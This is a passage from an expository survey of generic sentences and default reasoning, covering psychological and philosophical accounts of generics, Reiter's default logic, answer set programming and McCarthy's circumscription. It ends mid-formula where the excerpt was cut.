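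A study described in *Generics Articulate Default Generalizations* (Leslie 2012) is evidence against the idea that people accept the mosquito sentence only because they overestimate how many mosquitoes are infected. Sandeep Prasada and colleagues asked participants to estimate percentages as well as judge the sentences. Participants gave much higher percentages for the paperback group than for the dangerous group, but endorsed the sentences in the dangerous group much more often.

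### Comparing probabilities

Ariel Cohen keeps the idea that generics are about frequency but adds conditions on what to compare. In his theory, "Ks are F" can be true in two ways. Let Alt(F) be the relevant alternatives to the property F, including F itself, and Alt(K) the kinds with which one would compare K. An absolute generic is true when

P(F | K, Alt(F)) > 0.5

which means that a K that has one of the alternatives is more likely than not to have F. A relative generic is true when

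P(F | K, Alt(F)) > P(F | Alt(K), Alt(F))

which means that such a K is more likely to have F than a comparable member of the alternative kinds.

This account explains why "ducks lay eggs" is true and "ducks are female" is false. If the alternatives to laying eggs are other ways of producing young, male ducks are excluded from the calculation because they do none of these things. For "ducks are female", the alternatives are being female and being male, so all ducks are included and only about half are female. The mosquito sentence is true as a relative generic, because a mosquito is more likely to carry the virus than an arbitrary insect.

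Requiring a probability above one half does not rule out "books are paperbacks", since far more than half of books are paperbacks. Cohen therefore also requires the probability to hold in every salient division of the kind. This rules out "bees are sterile", which is true of most bees but not of queens. Dividing books by their binding would rule out "books are paperbacks" in the same way. But dividing ravens by colour would rule out "ravens are black", so the theory cannot be applied without a way to decide which divisions are salient.

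The relative reading also has counterexamples. Humans are more likely to be autistic than other mammals are, but "humans are autistic" does not sound true. Suppose also that fleas carried the West Nile virus at a higher rate than mosquitoes and outnumbered all other insects. The relative reading would then make the mosquito sentence false, because a mosquito would be less likely than an arbitrary insect to carry the virus. This seems wrong, because a mosquito bite would be as dangerous as before. The philosopher Bernhard Nickel imagines that a few Dutch sailors are among the best in the world, a larger share than in neighbouring countries, while most are terrible. Cohen's theory makes "Dutchmen are good sailors" true in this case, although it sounds false.

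### What is normal for a kind

Nicholas Asher, Michael Morreau and Francis Jeffry Pelletier explain generics through normality instead of frequency. In their account, "Ks are F" is true when each K would be F if things went as normally as possible for it in the relevant respect. "Dogs have four legs" is true despite three-legged dogs, because each of them would have had four legs if not for an accident or a birth defect.

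This account fits defeasible inference most closely. If dogs have four legs and Fido is a dog, we can reasonably conclude that Fido has four legs, since we have no reason to think he is abnormal. The account also explains why people reject "books are paperbacks". Hardbacks are a minority, but they are not abnormal.

Generics about ducks and mosquitoes are harder to explain. A male duck that lays no eggs is normal, so Pelletier and Asher restrict "ducks lay eggs" to female ducks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the same restriction would make "ducks are female" true, and that a restriction to males would make "ducks don't lay eggs" true. Asher and Pelletier later revised their account to address this objection. There is also some experimental evidence against the restriction. People are more likely to judge that an arbitrary duck lays eggs than that it is female. If they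 had silently limited "ducks lay eggs" to females, they should not make this mistake.

Nickel's own account allows a kind to have several ways of being normal, and a generic statement requires only that the members normal in one of these ways have the property. "Ducks lay eggs" can then be true without making male ducks abnormal, because laying eggs can be one normal way for ducks to reproduce. However, being a paperback is surely one normal way to be a book, so the account must limit which ways count or it would make "books are paperbacks" true. Nickel looks for that limit in what explains the kind's features.

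No version of normality fits the mosquito example well, since carrying the virus is not normal for a mosquito in any obvious sense. Cohen also objects that nobody has defined normality independently of the sentences it is meant to explain. The standard seems to change from sentence to sentence. For "this machine crushes oranges" it is the machine working as intended, and for "Bob jumps 8.90 meters" it is Bob's best performance.

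### Generics as the mind's default

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie bases her account of generics on psychology. Infants generalize in their first year, long before they know any quantifiers. If one object rattles when shaken, they expect similar objects to rattle too. Leslie proposes that generics express this early, automatic way of generalizing, while "all" and "most" require the mind to depart from it.

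This would explain why no known language has a word for Gen. Leslie compares the mind to a teenager who never tidies his room. He has to be asked to tidy it, but not to leave it untidy. Likewise, a speaker needs a word like "all" only to call for a generalization other than the default.

On her account, people accept a generic that holds for only a small share of a kind if the property is characteristic of the kind, as laying eggs is of ducks, or strikingly dangerous, as carrying the virus is in mosquitoes. They reject a generic that holds for a large share if the exceptions have a definite property of their own, as with "books are paperbacks", where the other books are hardbacks. An uninfected mosquito has no such property and merely lacks the virus.

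These factors classify all three examples correctly, but they describe when people accept a generic and do not give an exact condition for its truth. The term "characteristic" also needs explaining about as much as "normal" does. In *A New Look at the 'Generic Overgeneralisation' Effect*, Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall doubt that the account explains why people accept "Italians are good skiers" but not "Canadians are right-handed".

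Andrei Cimpian and colleagues tested the effect of danger in 2010. They told participants what percentage of an invented animal, the lorch, had purple feathers, and sometimes added that the feathers were poisonous. When the percentage was low, participants accepted the generic more often if the feathers were described as poisonous. Mirabile and colleagues confirmed in preregistered experiments that danger makes generics more acceptable, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the effect. Danger may therefore be only part of the explanation for the mosquito sentence.

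### "All ducks lay eggs"

If generics are the default, people should sometimes treat a quantified statement as a generic, and young children should do so most. Leslie and the psychologist Susan Gelman showed four-year-olds eight pictures of invented animals called gorps, six of which had curly hair. The children said yes to "do gorps have curly hair?" on 83% of trials. They said yes to "do all of these gorps have curly hair?" on only 21%, so they understood "all" and could see the exceptions. But they said yes to "do all gorps have curly hair?" on 51%, with the same pictures in front of them.

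Leslie and colleagues then looked for the same error in adults. They gave 56 English speakers 72 statements, each in one of three forms, as in "ducks lay eggs", "some ducks lay eggs" and "all ducks lay eggs". Participants accepted 51% of the false universals about characteristics that only one sex has, such as "all ducks lay eggs" and "all lions have manes". They accepted 78% of universals like "all tigers have stripes", which have only a few abnormal exceptions. They accepted 13% of universals like "all cars have radios" and 14% of those like "all sharks attack swimmers". The error therefore seems limited to properties that belong to the nature of the kind.

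The follow-up experiments tested the more ordinary explanations that participants had taken "all ducks" to mean all species of duck, or all female ducks. Before asking the question, the experimenters told 27 new participants that there were 431 million ducks in the world, and gave similar figures for the other kinds. Acceptance of universals like "all ducks lay eggs" fell to 30%. Another 16 participants judged the statements and then paraphrased them. Only 1% of all paraphrases mentioned subkinds and 1.6% a restricted group such as females, whereas participants paraphrased 36% of the universals as generics.

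Ignorance does not explain the result either. Forty people judged both the universals and statements such as "male ducks lay eggs". In 40% of cases where the universals came first, people accepted the universal but correctly rejected the statement about the sex that lacks the trait. This fell to 19% when the statements about one sex came first. The researchers had to drop one item, though, because 73% of participants believed that female cardinals are red.

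In the last experiment, 40 people rated their preference between "all ducks lay eggs" and a true alternative, such as "some ducks do not lay eggs", on a scale from 1 (the alternative) to 6 (the universal). The average for statements of this type was 3.56. Most answers were near the ends of the scale, so people who preferred the false universal were generally confident.

### Objections to the default account

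Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, review the evidence that people understand quantified statements as generics by default, and find that much of it has other explanations. People often use "all" loosely to mean "very many", and "all ducks lay eggs" can also describe what ducks do collectively. The original experiments controlled for the alternative explanations one at a time, and with each control people wrongly accepted such statements less often, so the alternatives together might still account for all of the errors. The experiments also tested mainly "all", which is not enough to show that people understand every quantifier this way.

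The main rival explanation is that listeners limit a quantifier to the things under discussion. If someone says "There was rhubarb in the pie. Everyone developed a rash", we understand "everyone" to mean the people who ate the pie. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Stockall and Katsos (2019), in *Contextualising generic and universal generalisations*, tested this in English and Greek. Participants might read about three all-white tigers at a zoo, then judge "all tigers have stripes", "all the tigers have stripes" or "each tiger has stripes". If people were replacing universals with generics, the wording should make little difference. If they were limiting the quantifier to the context, they should accept "each tiger" and "all the tigers" less often than "all tigers", because the first two refer to the tigers just mentioned. The results matched the second prediction.

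This is good evidence that context matters, but it comes from statements with few exceptions, like the one about tigers. Leslie and colleagues treat the duck statements as the clearest cases, and for those they can still cite the paraphrases and the people who had just rejected "male ducks lay eggs". The experiments show that adults often agree to "all" while knowing of exceptions, but not whether an automatic default is the cause.

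A second dispute concerns how much people infer from a generic. In another experiment with lorches, Cimpian and colleagues found that people accepted a generic when, on average, about 69% of the animals had the property, but when told the generic, they estimated that about 96% had it. For "most", the figures were almost equal, at 77% and 78%. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal objected that the first figure averaged all the percentages at which people accepted a sentence. By that method, "at least one rhino has four legs" would seem to require about 50%, although a single rhino is enough. When they instead asked people to set the minimum percentage on a sliding scale, they still found a gap for generics, but also for "most", "some", "typically" and "usually", so the gap does not appear to be special to generics.

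Newer evidence supports a related view, that generics express learned associations. In *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, Rothermund and Deutsch (2025) taught participants about two invented kinds, one after the other. Participants were more likely to accept a generic if only one kind had the trait, but only when they had learned about that kind second. A learner has nothing to compare the first kind with, so its distinctive traits do not stand out. Cohen's theory also favours distinctive traits, but gives no reason for the order of learning to matter. The finding supports an account based on memory, but does not show that people turn "all" into a generic.

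### What a knowledge base can take from a generic

It would be convenient if every true generic could become a default rule. The linguist Manfred Krifka proposed in 1987 that generics express such rules. In *Genericity* (2002), an earlier version of his survey, Cohen attributes to McCarthy and Reiter the similar view that "birds fly" is a convention of conversation. Under this convention, a listener who hears that Tweety is a bird may infer that Tweety flies unless told otherwise.

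Cohen shows that true generics do not always match reasonable default rules. If someone is a primary school teacher, it is reasonable to assume that she is a woman, but "primary school teachers are female" is not a true generic. "Bulgarians are good weightlifters" is true, but it is not reasonable to assume that a particular Bulgarian is a good weightlifter. A knowledge base that turned generics into default rules would therefore miss some useful rules and include some bad ones.

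The sentences below have much the same grammar, but they support very different conclusions about an individual.

| Sentence | Do people accept it? | What to conclude about one member |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles have three sides | Yes | It has three sides, without exception |
| Tigers are striped | Yes | It is striped, unless there is reason to think otherwise |
| Ducks lay eggs | Yes | It lays eggs if it is a fertile adult female |
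| Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus | Yes | It probably does not carry the virus, but a bite is a risk |
| Books are paperbacks | Mostly no | It is probably a paperback |

Each row needs its own encoding. The triangle sentence is a strict rule, and the tiger sentence is a default rule. The duck sentence can also be a default rule, but only with added conditions about sex and age that the English leaves out. The paperback sentence is false as a generic, but the proportion of books that are paperbacks is worth storing.

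The mosquito sentence would be harmful as a default rule, since it would give the wrong answer for more than 99% of mosquitoes. It is useful because of the harm infection can do. Neufeld and colleagues similarly note that someone may sensibly refuse to swim with sharks while knowing that an attack is very unlikely. To use such sentences well, a system needs estimates of the risk and the harm, and a way to weigh them. People already seem somewhat less ready to apply a generic statement to an individual when it describes something dangerous. In an experiment with invented creatures called glippets, children and adults who heard that "glippets love to play with fire" were less willing to expect it of a new glippet than those who heard that "glippets love to play with toys".

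The same sentence can carry different information on different occasions. If somebody says that nobody in India eats beef, the reply "Indians do eat beef" requires only that some do. Bosse argues in a thesis that generics are non-specific by nature, and true if at least one of several generalizations holds. If so, we can accept a generic without knowing which generalization to store, and must work that out from context or other knowledge of the subject.

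If adults accept "all ducks lay eggs" in half of their answers, then an "all" from a textbook or an expert is weak evidence for a strict rule. The person who enters the rule should first check for exceptions, such as male ducks in this example.

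## Default rules and the sets of beliefs they allow

Programs could reason by default before there was a logic for it. In PLANNER, the operator "thnot" succeeded whenever an attempt to prove its argument failed. Alain Colmerauer built the same device into Prolog in 1972, while working on a system that answered questions in ordinary language. Programmers now call it negation as failure. The program treats "not p" as true once it has tried and failed to prove p.

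In 1971 Sandewall brought the idea into logic with rules of the form "A, unless B ⇒ C", meaning that C follows if A can be proved and B cannot. Ivan Kramosil objected in 1975 that such rules either were meaningless or added nothing to ordinary logic. Reiter replied that Kramosil's proof relied on a faulty definition of a theorem.

McCarthy published his first account of circumscription in 1977, and in 1978 Reiter argued that negation as failure, the closed-world assumption and rules with exceptions were all forms of default reasoning. At MIT, Jon Doyle wrote a "truth maintenance system", a program that records the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief when those reasons fail. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a special issue with papers by McCarthy on circumscription, by Reiter on default logic, and by McDermott and Doyle on a third system. Denecker, Marek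 and Truszczyński, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, say these three papers did the most to make nonmonotonic reasoning a separate field.

McDermott and Doyle's logic adds an operator meaning "it is consistent that", so a default rule can be written as an ordinary formula of the language. Robert Moore proposed autoepistemic logic in the mid-1980s in reaction to theirs. It has an operator for belief and describes what an ideal reasoner would believe if it always knew what it did and did not believe.

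### The form of a default rule

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats conclusions reached by default as beliefs that later observations may overturn. His rules have three parts:

α : β / γ

Here α is the prerequisite, β the justification and γ the conclusion. If we believe α, and β is consistent with everything we believe, we may believe γ. The rule for birds is

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

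A rule with a variable is shorthand for one rule per named individual, so this rule covers Tweety, Rosa and anyone else named in the knowledge base.

Unlike Reiter's 1978 version, this rule does not list its exceptions. "No penguin flies" remains a separate strict rule, and someone who learns of another flightless species can add another such rule without changing the one about birds. The rule about birds is therefore usable even if the list of exceptions is never complete.

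A default theory is a pair (D, W), where D is a set of default rules and W is a set of ordinary logical sentences that we take as certain.

### Extensions

The condition "consistent with everything we believe" is circular, because the beliefs we end up with depend on which rules we apply, and those beliefs also determine which rules we may apply. Reiter handles this by guessing the final set of beliefs and then checking the guess.

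An acceptable set of beliefs should contain the facts in W and all their logical consequences. It should also contain the conclusion of every default rule whose prerequisite it contains and whose justification is consistent with it. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, show that these requirements are too weak. Suppose there are no facts, and the only rule is "if it is consistent that Tweety is healthy, conclude that Tweety flies". The set containing the belief that Tweety is ill and its logical consequences meets the requirements, because that belief stops the rule from applying, even though nothing supports it. Requiring the set to be minimal does not help, because no smaller subset of these beliefs meets the requirements.

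Reiter's check removes unsupported beliefs like this one:

1. Guess a set S of final beliefs.
2. Start again from the facts in W. Draw every conclusion that follows by classical deduction and by the default rules whose justifications are consistent with S.
3. Compare the result with S. If they are the same, S is an extension.

We use the guess only to test justifications, never as a premise, so the result leaves out any unsupported belief. In the example, the guess that Tweety is ill blocks the only rule, so the result contains only logical truths and doesn't match the guess.

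In symbols, let Cn(U) be the set of all classical consequences of U. For any set S, Γ(S) is the smallest set U such that

- W ⊆ U
- Cn(U) = U
- for every rule α : β / γ in D, if α ∈ U and S ⊬ ¬β, then γ ∈ U

where S ⊬ ¬β means that there is no proof of ¬β from S. A set E is an extension of (D, W) exactly when Γ(E) = E. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point of Γ, because the operation returns it unchanged.

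The definition gives no method for finding a good guess, but Reiter proved that every extension consists of everything that follows from W together with the conclusions of some of the default rules. So it is enough to try each combination of rules.

### Tweety, before and after

Suppose W contains Bird(tweety) and the strict rules that all penguins are birds and that no penguin flies. The only default rule is the one for birds. Tweety is the only named individual, so the two guesses to check are the consequences of W alone and those consequences plus Flies(tweety).

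The guess without Flies(tweety) fails because nothing in it contradicts Flies(tweety), so the default rule applies and adds that belief. When the guess includes Flies(tweety), applying the rule gives back the same set, so the guess passes. The only extension therefore contains Flies(tweety). It also contains ¬Penguin(tweety), which follows from Flies(tweety) and the rule that penguins do not fly.

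If we add Penguin(tweety) to W, the facts alone entail ¬Flies(tweety). The guess that contains only what the facts entail therefore blocks the default rule and passes the check. The guess with Flies(tweety) is now inconsistent because it also contains ¬Flies(tweety). It blocks the rule too, so the result no longer contains Flies(tweety) and the guess fails the check. The only extension is the one in which Tweety does not fly. Adding one fact has removed two conclusions without any change to the rules.

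This protection covers only conflicts that involve default rules. If W itself is inconsistent, for example because of a clerical error, the theory's only extension contains every sentence of the language.

### The Nixon diamond

When two default rules conflict, there may be more than one extension, as with Nixon, the Quaker and Republican:

Quaker(x) : Pacifist(x) / Pacifist(x)

Republican(x) : ¬Pacifist(x) / ¬Pacifist(x)

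The name "Nixon diamond" comes from the usual diagram, in which lines run up from Nixon to Quakers and to Republicans and meet again at pacifism. There are four guesses to check.

| Guess about Nixon | Rules that apply | Result | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view either way | Both | Pacifist and not a pacifist | No |
| Pacifist | Quaker rule | Pacifist | Yes |
| Not a pacifist | Republican rule | Not a pacifist | Yes |
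| Pacifist and not a pacifist | Neither | No view either way | No |

In 1978 Reiter called theories like this "clearly unacceptable", because the conclusions depend on which rule one applies first. By 1980 he had relaxed this view and treated each extension as a set of beliefs that someone could reasonably hold.

Credulous inference accepts whatever holds in at least one extension, and skeptical inference accepts only what holds in all of them. Credulous inference lets us conclude both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he is not, so it is unsafe to combine its conclusions. Skeptical inference lets us conclude neither. Credulous inference can suit planning or fault diagnosis, where each extension can be a different plan or explanation and one good one may be all we want. A system that answers factual questions should usually be skeptical, since it has no reason to prefer one extension to another.

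Even skeptical inference can yield too many conclusions. Denecker and colleagues discuss a version in which most Republicans are hawks, most Quakers are doves, nobody is both a hawk and a dove, and some people are neither. Nixon is a hawk in one extension and a dove in the other, so "Nixon is a hawk or a dove" holds in both. But we know in advance that at least one of the two rules fails for him, and both may fail. Denecker and colleagues argue that applying neither rule would be more rational.

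Default logic can also support too few conclusions. In another of their examples, most Swedes have blond hair and most Japanese people have black hair. If we know only that Boris is Swedish or Japanese, it seems reasonable to expect his hair to be blond or black. Default logic does not support this, because each rule has a particular nationality as its prerequisite, and we cannot prove that Boris has either one. If we then see that his hair is black, we would guess that he is Japanese, but the rules only allow inferences from nationality to hair color.

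Denecker and colleagues trace both problems to the translation from English. "Most birds fly" describes birds, whereas Reiter's rule also refers to what the knowledge base contains. As a statement about the world, his rule would be "every bird flies unless the knowledge base shows that it does not". One bird whose inability to fly is unrecorded would make this false, even if most birds fly. Reiter's rule makes more sense as a policy for forming beliefs, and a good policy can still lead to a false belief. However, a policy based only on whether a conclusion is consistent will miss other conclusions that "most birds fly" gives us reason to believe.

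### Theories with no extension

Some default theories have no extension at all. A single rule is enough:

: ¬Flies(tweety) / Flies(tweety)

The rule has no prerequisite. If it is consistent that Tweety does not fly, we conclude that Tweety flies. If a guess leaves out Flies(tweety), the rule applies and adds it. If a guess includes Flies(tweety), the rule does not apply, and nothing else supports Flies(tweety). The guess therefore fails the check either way.

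An extension has to satisfy every rule at once, so adding this rule to a large knowledge base about birds, boats and airlines leaves no acceptable set of beliefs about anything, not just Tweety. Skeptical inference then breaks down in a way that resembles explosion, because when there are no extensions, every sentence trivially holds in all of them.

Reiter avoided this by concentrating on normal defaults, in which the justification is the same as the conclusion, as in the rules about birds, Quakers and Republicans. Theories whose default rules are all normal have several useful properties:

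- They always have at least one extension.
- Any two different extensions contradict each other.
- Adding more normal rules never destroys an extension. Each old extension survives, possibly with additions. Reiter calls this property semi-monotonicity.

A reasoner can also build the extensions directly instead of guessing them. It puts the rules in some order and repeatedly applies the first applicable rule that would add something new, until none is left. Different orders can give different extensions, and every extension comes from some order.

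Even with semi-monotonicity, adding a default rule can remove a conclusion. With only the Quaker rule, there is one extension, and Nixon is a pacifist in it. Adding the Republican rule leaves that extension in place but creates a second one in which he is not a pacifist, so a skeptic no longer concludes that he is.

In his 1980 paper, Reiter wrote that he knew of "no naturally occurring default" that needed any other form. This did not last long.

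### Rules that go wrong together

Reiter and Criscuolo withdraw the claim in a report that they published in shorter form as *On Interacting Defaults* (1981). Everyday default rules are normal when taken one at a time, but together they can produce unwanted conclusions.

Consider again the rules about dropouts and adults:

Dropout(x) : Adult(x) / Adult(x)

Adult(x) : Employed(x) / Employed(x)

If John is a dropout, we can conclude by the dropout rule that he is an adult, and then by the adult rule that he is employed. Nothing in the theory contradicts either step, so the theory has only one extension, in which John is employed. This inference chains two uses of "typically", which is no safer than chaining two uses of "most". Most dropouts could be adults, and most adults employed, even if most dropouts were unemployed.

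The student variant has three rules instead of two: university students are typically adults, adults are typically employed, and university students are typically not employed. If Maureen is a student, there are two extensions, one in which she has a job and one in which she doesn't. People regard only the second as sensible. Reiter and Criscuolo consider this a serious fault, because a basic premise of default logic is that every extension is an acceptable set of beliefs.

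Their repair is to rewrite the rule about adults so that it mentions the troublesome class:

Adult(x) : Employed(x) ∧ ¬Student(x) / Employed(x)

We know that Maureen is a student, so the justification is inconsistent with our beliefs and the rule does not apply to her. If all we know about Bill is that he is an adult, his having a job and not being a student is consistent with our beliefs, so we conclude that he has a job without having to prove that he is not a student. The same change, with Dropout in place of Student, prevents the unwanted conclusion about John.

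Reiter and Criscuolo call such rules semi-normal, meaning that the justification includes the conclusion plus a further condition. Two normal rules can sometimes replace a semi-normal one. If adults are typically not students, one rule can conclude that an adult is not a student, and another that an adult who is not a student has a job. The rule "adults are typically married" wrongly covers 21-year-olds, but the same method does not work there, because few people would think to include a rule that adults are typically not 21.

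Sandewall describes another case where normal rules were not enough. His 1971 rule for reasoning about change was that an object keeps a property after an action unless the action ends it. Reiter rewrote this as a normal rule, under which the object keeps the property if that is consistent. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a short sequence of events for which the normal version gives the wrong answer. Paul Morris attributed the error to the use of normal rules, and his non-normal replacement was equivalent to Sandewall's original.

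### What the repair costs

Semi-normal rules lose the guarantees that made normal rules attractive. In particular, there may be no extension. Suppose Ann comes to a party unless Ben does, Ben comes unless Carl does, and Carl comes unless Ann does:

: Ann ∧ ¬Ben / Ann

: Ben ∧ ¬Carl / Ben

: Carl ∧ ¬Ann / Carl

If we guess that only Ann comes, then Carl stays away, so Ben's rule applies and he comes too. If we guess that Ann and Ben both come, Ann's rule no longer applies. The other guesses fail for similar reasons. Any one or two of these rules have an extension, but all three together have none.

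Semi-monotonicity also fails, but this loss is partly welcome. Suppose Mary is an adult who lives in a university hall. The rewritten rule about adults lets us conclude that she has a job. If we add a rule that residents of the hall are typically students, Mary is a student in the only extension, and we no longer conclude that she has a job. Withdrawing that conclusion is sensible, but it also means that conclusions a program draws from only some of the rules are no longer guaranteed to hold in at least one extension of the full set.

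Other researchers changed the definition of an extension instead. In Witold Łukaszewicz's 1988 version, a rule does not apply if its conclusion would contradict the justification of a rule already in use. Every theory then has an extension, including the one-rule theory about Tweety, whose rule never applies. But this version also brings back the unwanted extension in which Mary has a job. If we apply the adult rule first, we assume that Mary is not a student, and this assumption blocks the rule about the hall.

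Delgrande and Schaub compare this version with three others in *Expressing Default Logic Variants in Default Logic*. One difference is how they treat incompatible assumptions. Suppose the rules are "if it may rain, take an umbrella" and "if it may stay dry, take sunglasses". Reiter's logic applies both, because each justification is consistent with the final beliefs, even though it cannot both rain and stay dry. Some of the variants allow only one of the two rules in each extension. Delgrande and Schaub also show how to translate all four variants into Reiter's original logic, so at least in theory, none of them can express anything that his rules cannot.

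### Why one cannot add rules one at a time

In ordinary logic, a set of true statements about the world stays true when someone adds another true statement. Reiter and Criscuolo call this extensibility. It allows many people to build a knowledge base together without reading each other's work, because each person only has to check that their own statements are true.

Default rules do not work this way. "Adults are typically employed" is a good rule until somebody adds rules about students. The new rules are true, but the person who adds them has to find the rule about adults and change it. The next person, who adds retired people, has to change it again. The rule about adults thus acquires a list of exceptions like the one Reiter removed from the rule about birds. The new list is less troublesome, because nobody has to prove that Bill is not a student before using the rule, but somebody still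 has to write it.

These errors are also hard to detect. A theorem prover can find a contradiction in a classical knowledge base, but the theory that lets us infer that John, the dropout, has a job is consistent. By Reiter's results, every extension of a normal default theory with consistent facts is also consistent, so only a person who knows something about dropouts can see that the answer is wrong.

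Choosing the right repair takes knowledge of the classes involved, because rules of the same form can need different repairs. "Quakers are typically pacifists" and "Republicans are typically not pacifists" have the same form as "adults are typically employed" and "full-time students are typically not employed". Reiter and Criscuolo want no conclusion about whether a Quaker who is a Republican is a pacifist, so each rule has to mention the other class. But they do want to conclude that an adult who is a full-time student has no job, so only the rule about adults has to change.

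They propose a program that looks for rules that may interact and prompts the designer to decide how to handle them. For two rules with opposite conclusions, it would first try to prove that nothing can fall under both. If it could not, it would prompt the designer for an assumption about the overlap and rewrite the rules to match. This is sensible for a small knowledge base, but a thousand rules form almost half a million pairs, and checking pairs with opposite conclusions would miss the dropout example, where the conclusions of the two rules do not conflict.

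Writing every exception into the rule about adults from the start, for example by restricting it to adults who have finished their education, would require its author to foresee every class that anyone will ever add, which is the qualification problem again. A more promising approach is to build a general policy into the logic, such as letting rules about narrower classes override rules about wider ones. This would settle the case of the students without any rewriting, but it would not help with the dropouts, because no rule about their employment exists to override the one about adults.

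### How hard it is to compute

Default reasoning with first-order logic cannot be fully automated. A complete theorem prover for classical first-order logic will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows, but it may run forever if the conclusion does not follow. To apply the rule about birds, a program must establish that there is no proof that Tweety does not fly, and no algorithm can do this in every case. Brewka and colleagues point out that a conclusion may therefore follow from a default theory without any algorithm being able to establish it.

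The problem becomes solvable in the propositional case, where there are no variables and only a finite stock of statements such as Flies(tweety), but it is still very hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A large sudoku is similar, since it may take a long time to solve but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. Finding an extension is harder than solving problems in NP, because even checking a guess can be difficult. We have to show that the justifications are consistent with all our beliefs, and testing consistency is itself like solving a large sudoku.

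In 1992 Georg Gottlob determined the complexity of the propositional problems. Deciding whether a theory has an extension, and deciding whether a conclusion holds in at least one, are complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP, which means they are as hard as any problem in that class. Someone with an imaginary device that answers any NP question instantly could quickly check a solution to a Σ₂ᵖ problem. Deciding whether a conclusion holds in every extension is complete for the complementary class, Π₂ᵖ, in which one could quickly check counterexamples with the same device.

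Reasoning with default rules has two separate sources of difficulty, ordinary deduction and the choice of which rules to apply. Thirty rules give more than a billion combinations. Brewka and colleagues note that even with a theorem prover that answered every question in a single step, choosing the rules would still be as hard as the hardest problems in NP. These results describe the worst case, and many theories are much easier. As partial compensation, default logic can express some bodies of knowledge in exponentially less space than classical logic can.

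For the consistency test, Reiter and Criscuolo suggest starting from what we know about Tweety and following only the strict rules. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, this search never reaches penguins. Assuming that Tweety can fly and looking for a contradiction would instead lead through every exception in turn: Tweety is then not a penguin, not an ostrich, not a dead bird, and so on. Reiter and Criscuolo also propose stopping the search after a fixed number of steps and assuming that there is no exception further away. The system then always gives an answer, though it is sometimes wrong.

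### Answer set programming

The form of default logic in practical use restricts what the rules may contain. In answer set programming, each part of a rule is built from simple statements, such as "Tweety flies", and their negations. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz gave such programs their standard meaning in 1988, and later extended it to cover two kinds of negation. Here is the bird example:

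```
bird(X)   :- robin(X).
bird(X)   :- penguin(X).
-flies(X) :- penguin(X).
flies(X)  :- bird(X), not -flies(X).
robin(rosa).
bird(tweety).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". The minus sign is ordinary negation, so "-flies(X)" means that X does not fly. The word "not" is negation as failure. The fourth line means that X flies if X is a bird and the program cannot derive that X does not fly. This is Reiter's rule for birds in a different notation.

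An answer set corresponds to an extension. This program has one, in which Rosa and Tweety are both birds and both fly. If we add the line "penguin(tweety).", the new answer set contains "-flies(tweety)" instead of "flies(tweety)", and Rosa still flies. Unlike in full default logic, these rules run in only one direction, so the original program entails that Tweety flies, but not that Tweety is not a penguin.

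To check whether a guessed set is an answer set, we delete every rule that contains "not p" for some p in the guess, drop the remaining "not" conditions, and see what follows from the rules that are left. If the result matches the guess, the guess is an answer set. Because this check is quick, deciding whether a program without variables has an answer set is only NP-complete, one level below full propositional default logic in the polynomial hierarchy. Solvers replace variables with every relevant name, then search for answer sets with techniques similar to those used for logic puzzles.

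The choice between the two kinds of negation can matter a great deal. In an example of McCarthy's, a school bus may cross a railway line if no train is coming. The rule "cross :- not train." lets the bus cross whenever the program has no information about trains. The rule "cross :- -train." lets it cross only if the program can prove that no train is coming. Whoever writes a rule has to decide whether a lack of information is enough to justify its conclusion.

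Having many answer sets, or none, can look like a defect in a theory of belief, but both are useful in programming. A programmer can describe a problem so that each answer set is one solution. For example, a program for placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another has 92 answer sets. The programmer can also exclude bad solutions by taking a rule that would leave the program without an answer set, like the one in the one-rule theory about Tweety, and attaching it to the conditions that a solution must not meet.

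Most practical uses are of this kind. Spack, a package manager for supercomputers, uses an answer set solver called clingo to choose versions of programs that work together. Other applications include timetabling, planning and product configuration. Solvers can apply default rules to large problems in these areas, but the problems usually have clear boundaries and a known list of objects. Size can still be an obstacle unless the solver can rule out most instances of a rule early, because a rule with three variables has a billion instances if there are a thousand names.

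The restricted language does not remove the interaction between rules. To keep the program from giving jobs to students and dropouts, its author would have to write something like this:

```
employed(X) :- adult(X), not -employed(X), not student(X), not dropout(X).
```

Programmers often replace the growing list with a single condition such as "not exceptional(X)", and state in separate rules which people are exceptional. They then don't have to edit the rule about adults when they add a new class, but they still have to know that the rule exists and remember to declare an exception to it.

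## Assuming that as little as possible is abnormal

An ordinary sentence of logic can also carry a single catch-all condition such as "not exceptional". In McCarthy's rule about birds, the condition is an abnormality predicate, Ab:

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Flies(x))

This means that every bird that is not abnormal flies. Ordinary deduction cannot apply this rule to Tweety without a proof that Tweety is not abnormal, so circumscription assumes that Ab is true of as few things as the facts allow. McCarthy kept the rule as an ordinary sentence, whereas Reiter added a new kind of rule to logic. Circumscription instead changes which models are considered, so that a conclusion follows if it is true in every model with as little abnormality as possible.

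### Minimal models

The definition that McCarthy published in 1980 compares models two at a time. Model M is at least as small as model N if

- they contain the same individuals,
- every predicate except Ab is true of the same individuals in both, and
- everything that is abnormal in M is also abnormal in N.

M is strictly smaller than N if, in addition, something is abnormal in N but not in M. A model is minimal if no model of the facts is strictly smaller.

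One model is smaller than another if its set of abnormal individuals is a proper subset of the other's, not merely if it has fewer of them. If only Tweety is abnormal in one model, and only Rosa and Joe are abnormal in another, neither model is smaller. There can therefore be several minimal models, just as a default theory can have several extensions.

A formula can express the same idea. Let A(Ab) be all the facts joined by "and", and let A(P) be the same facts with another predicate P in place of Ab:

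A(Ab) ∧ ∀P [A(P) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → Ab(x)) → ∀x (Ab(x) → P(x))]

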